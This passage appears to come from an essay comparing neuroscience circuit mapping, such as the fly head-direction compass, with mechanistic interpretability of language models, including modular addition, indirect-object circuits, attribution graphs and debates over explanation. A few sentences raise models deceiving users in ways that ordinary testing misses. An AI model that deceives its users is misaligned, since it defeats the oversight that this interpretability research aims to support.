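The cells within a type are not especially uniform either. Turner-Evans and colleagues found that P-EN cells fire on average about 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than in the other, but the standard deviation across 12 cells was 3.7. The explanation still works, perhaps because the ring combines the output of many cells.

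Repetition did help, though. The toy ring suggests that an animal might need its repeated parts to match for its compass to work, apart from any help this gives researchers. If one neuron gets a constant drive of 2.2 instead of 2, a nearby bump drifts towards it, and the ring gradually loses the true heading.

If artificial networks follow the same pattern, interpretability researchers should do best on narrow tasks with a known right answer, and much worse on broad abilities that nobody can specify. They should also find that a complete wiring diagram isn't enough without a theory, as researchers have found with the roundworm.

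### Narrow tasks in artificial networks

In their history of the field, Barez and colleagues mention two well-known successes, both on narrow tasks: modular addition and the identification of indirect objects.

In modular addition, or clock arithmetic, 8 + 7 is 3. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer used waves to do it. On a 12-hour clock, one such wave turns each hour into 30 degrees, so 8 and 7 become 240 and 210. They add up to 450 degrees, which is the same angle as 90, the position of 3. The network can combine the two angles by multiplying, because

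cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(30° × (8 + 7 − c)). The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 4 scores nearly as high, at 0.87. A second wave, with 150 degrees per hour, adds 1 to the score for 3 and subtracts 0.87 from the score for 4, so the totals are 2 and 0. The real network used a clock with 113 hours and relied mainly on five waves. Removing those five ruined its answers, while removing the others did no harm.

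Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small predicts the indirect object in sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice. Others use that information to direct attention away from "Tom", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including some that take over when researchers remove the main copying heads.

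These cases share most of the features of the compass and the retina, but not the early theory:

| | Fly compass | Retinal motion | Modular addition | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task clear in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated parts | Around the ring | Across the retina | The same calculation for several waves | Several heads per job |
| Specific theory before the wiring | Yes | Yes | No | No |
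| Causal test | Creating a false heading | Killing starburst cells | Removing waves | Removing and altering heads |

Nobody had predicted that a transformer would use sine and cosine waves to do clock arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues discovered this by studying the trained network, where they could examine every weight. Full access can evidently make up for the lack of a theory, at least in a small network, so predictions based on the record of neuroscience are slightly too pessimistic here.

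The explanations may also carry over to other models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different components carried it out.

### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to explain a much wider range of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Using the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once. Many of the features represent something recognisable, such as Texas.

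For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms for the difference between the substitute and the real model, and keep the real model's attention patterns fixed. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer, and diagram these influences in an "attribution graph". They remove the parts that contribute little, group related features by hand, and test the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

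One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the model does use the intermediate step. But the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so working out the state first is only part of how the model reaches its answer.

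When the researchers asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point made the model write a line ending in "habit". This result also surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the substitute lacks some of the necessary features.

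Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The correction terms have no interpretation, and the method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. The team also chose its examples from the successes, which makes the examples a biased sample of how the model works.

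This broadly fits the prediction from neuroscience. The clearest explanations are for prompts that require something specific, like a capital or a rhyme. The success rate of a quarter is rough, since it depends on which prompts the team tried and which explanations its members found satisfying, but it would be remarkable for a neuroscientist trying to trace a chosen set of behaviours through an animal's brain.

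Results from 2026 have extended this work without changing the overall pattern. Some researchers now report that most neurons in a large language model have one main role, although others dispute how much that explains. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates feature labelling, which had taken people a lot of time. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that matter most for safety, such as deception that ordinary testing misses.

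### When several explanations fit

Competing explanations can each pass all the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

They first tried every possible circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time when run on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and counted the interpretations consistent with its activity. They found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

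One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Both descriptions are accurate, so knowing the neuron's formula and weights isn't enough to choose between them.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could be carrying it out. For a match to pass, changing a step of the algorithm had to affect the answer in the same way as making the corresponding change in the network. They tested two different algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly. Between the two, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network.

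The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to about 910,000 in networks with five. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't narrow them to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which might help with language models. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

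Some of this ambiguity arises because Méloux and colleagues allowed only explanations built from logic gates. The neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 2 is best described as counting its active inputs, but their method can't describe it that way. The 85 circuits that can each do the task alone also need not be 85 separate mechanisms, because they overlap and all of the network's parts are active together when it runs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter method should account for everything the network does and require a justification for anything left out.

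They also question whether a unique explanation is necessary, since several may be equally good for predicting or controlling a network. That is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions. If two of them disagree about an unusual input, it matters which one is right. The compass researchers had a smaller version of this problem with their local and global models, and made progress by finding an experiment for which the models predicted different results. Interpretability researchers can run such experiments far more easily, but they first have to think of a rival explanation to test.

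### Do complex systems resist this approach?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability as a whole is mistaken. In their view, AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that interact weakly and nonlinearly. Scientists predicting the weather and psychologists explaining a decision look for higher-level patterns instead of following every molecule or neuron.

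Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an explanation could be short enough to be useful. They think a person could work with about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. Any summary that short would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

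Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with several disappointing results. In 2020, researchers found that a popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after they randomised layers of the network. Researchers also thought they had identified what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind spent months analysing how its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did one task, and the explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

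That conclusion is too strong, given the results on modular addition and indirect objects. The compression argument also applies only to explaining a whole model at once. Researchers explained the fly's compass without explaining the rest of the fly, and their explanation fits in a few paragraphs. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because someone who wants to know whether a model will ever deceive its users needs more than an account of its typical behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues similarly concede that failing to find a problem in a model using their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

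Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to steer models directly. The fly's compass suggests that researchers need both this approach and circuit mapping. The central concept, the bump, is a pattern across many neurons, and researchers could see that it tracked the fly's heading even without knowing the wiring. They had to study individual cells and connections to explain why there is only one bump and how a turn moves it.

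Neuroscience offers some support for the pessimists. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain*, Grace Lindsay, who proposed testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks, told a workshop in 2023 that her field "is not delivering". After more than a century, it still has no general theory of the brain. If the compass and the retina are exceptions, they may be better evidence of which circuits are easy than of how far the method can go.

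### Was access the problem?

Optimists reply that neuroscience has been slow mainly because brains are hard to observe. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* asks the reader to imagine studying alien AI systems with the technology of the 1960s. Researchers can't copy, pause or restart the systems, each of which has had different training, and they can insert at most ten electrodes, all much larger than the circuits they want to study. James Olds and Peter Milner made more progress than most people would expect under much the same conditions when, in 1953, they found places in rats' brains where a small current acts as a reward.

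This example is of limited help because finding a place where a current changes behaviour gives researchers some control but doesn't explain what the surrounding circuit computes. The essay counts control as a form of interpretability, so its optimism is partly about control rather than explanation. It also suggests that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size, partly because their neurons are more sparsely connected. If so, better access wouldn't necessarily make artificial networks easier to interpret overall.

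Chris Olah made a similar case to neuroscientists at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. The talk isn't online, but according to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays* (2026), Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. The attendee agrees, because researchers have much fuller access to a model than to a mouse.

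A language model is certainly easier to experiment on. Whether it is easier to understand also depends on what there is to explain, and a language model has learned about law, chemistry and poetry, while the compass tracks a single angle. So researchers could fail to explain a language model even though they have already explained many circuits in brains. The attendee also objected that many people at the conference study brains because they care about animals, and would be more interested in a worm's intelligence than a machine's.

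The optimists' best argument may be speed. Lindsey and colleagues say that when circuit tracing works, an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting further tests, whereas the compass circuit took decades to map. Even so, a thousand prompts at one to two hours each would take one person 25 to 50 working weeks, which is why automated labelling matters. Other researchers want to automate much more of the process. *Mechanist* (2026), for example, presents AI as a scientific instrument for discovering mechanisms.

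Automation will speed up whatever the automated system is scored on, and prediction is much easier to score than explanation. Serre and Pavlick (2025) point out in *From Prediction to Understanding* that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well from a false account of how they move. They also describe AI models that learned to predict orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests the models hadn't learned the underlying laws. An automated researcher could produce thousands of descriptions that predict when a feature is active without explaining what the model does with it. To guard against this, it would have to generate rival explanations and run experiments that distinguish between them, as Kim and colleagues did.

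### Where the comparison breaks down

Scale is the most obvious difference. The region that contains the fly's compass has about 3,000 neurons, while the substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, 10,000 times as many. The compass also has a clear boundary and a single function, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms at work in almost every prompt they examined, some cooperating and some competing. When they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway led from Jordan to basketball, while another responded to the word "sport" and promoted sports in general.

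Neuroscientists can also keep building on old results, because evolution changes an animal's circuits slowly. Hulse and colleagues could combine decades of experiments because many of the region's cell types are recognisable in every fly, and some in other species of insect. A fly hatched in 20 years' time will have nearly the same compass. By contrast, AI companies often replace a model within a year or two, and most of its neurons may have no close counterpart in the next one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, had already been out for five months when Anthropic published its study of the model.

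An explanation that takes 25 years would therefore come too late to be useful for a particular language model, even if it would be a major achievement for a fly. Findings have to come within months or be about something that carries over from one model to the next. The studies that Hu and colleagues cite suggest that algorithms may carry over even when the components change, but the evidence comes mostly from narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that this holds for the broad abilities that make people want to understand these models.
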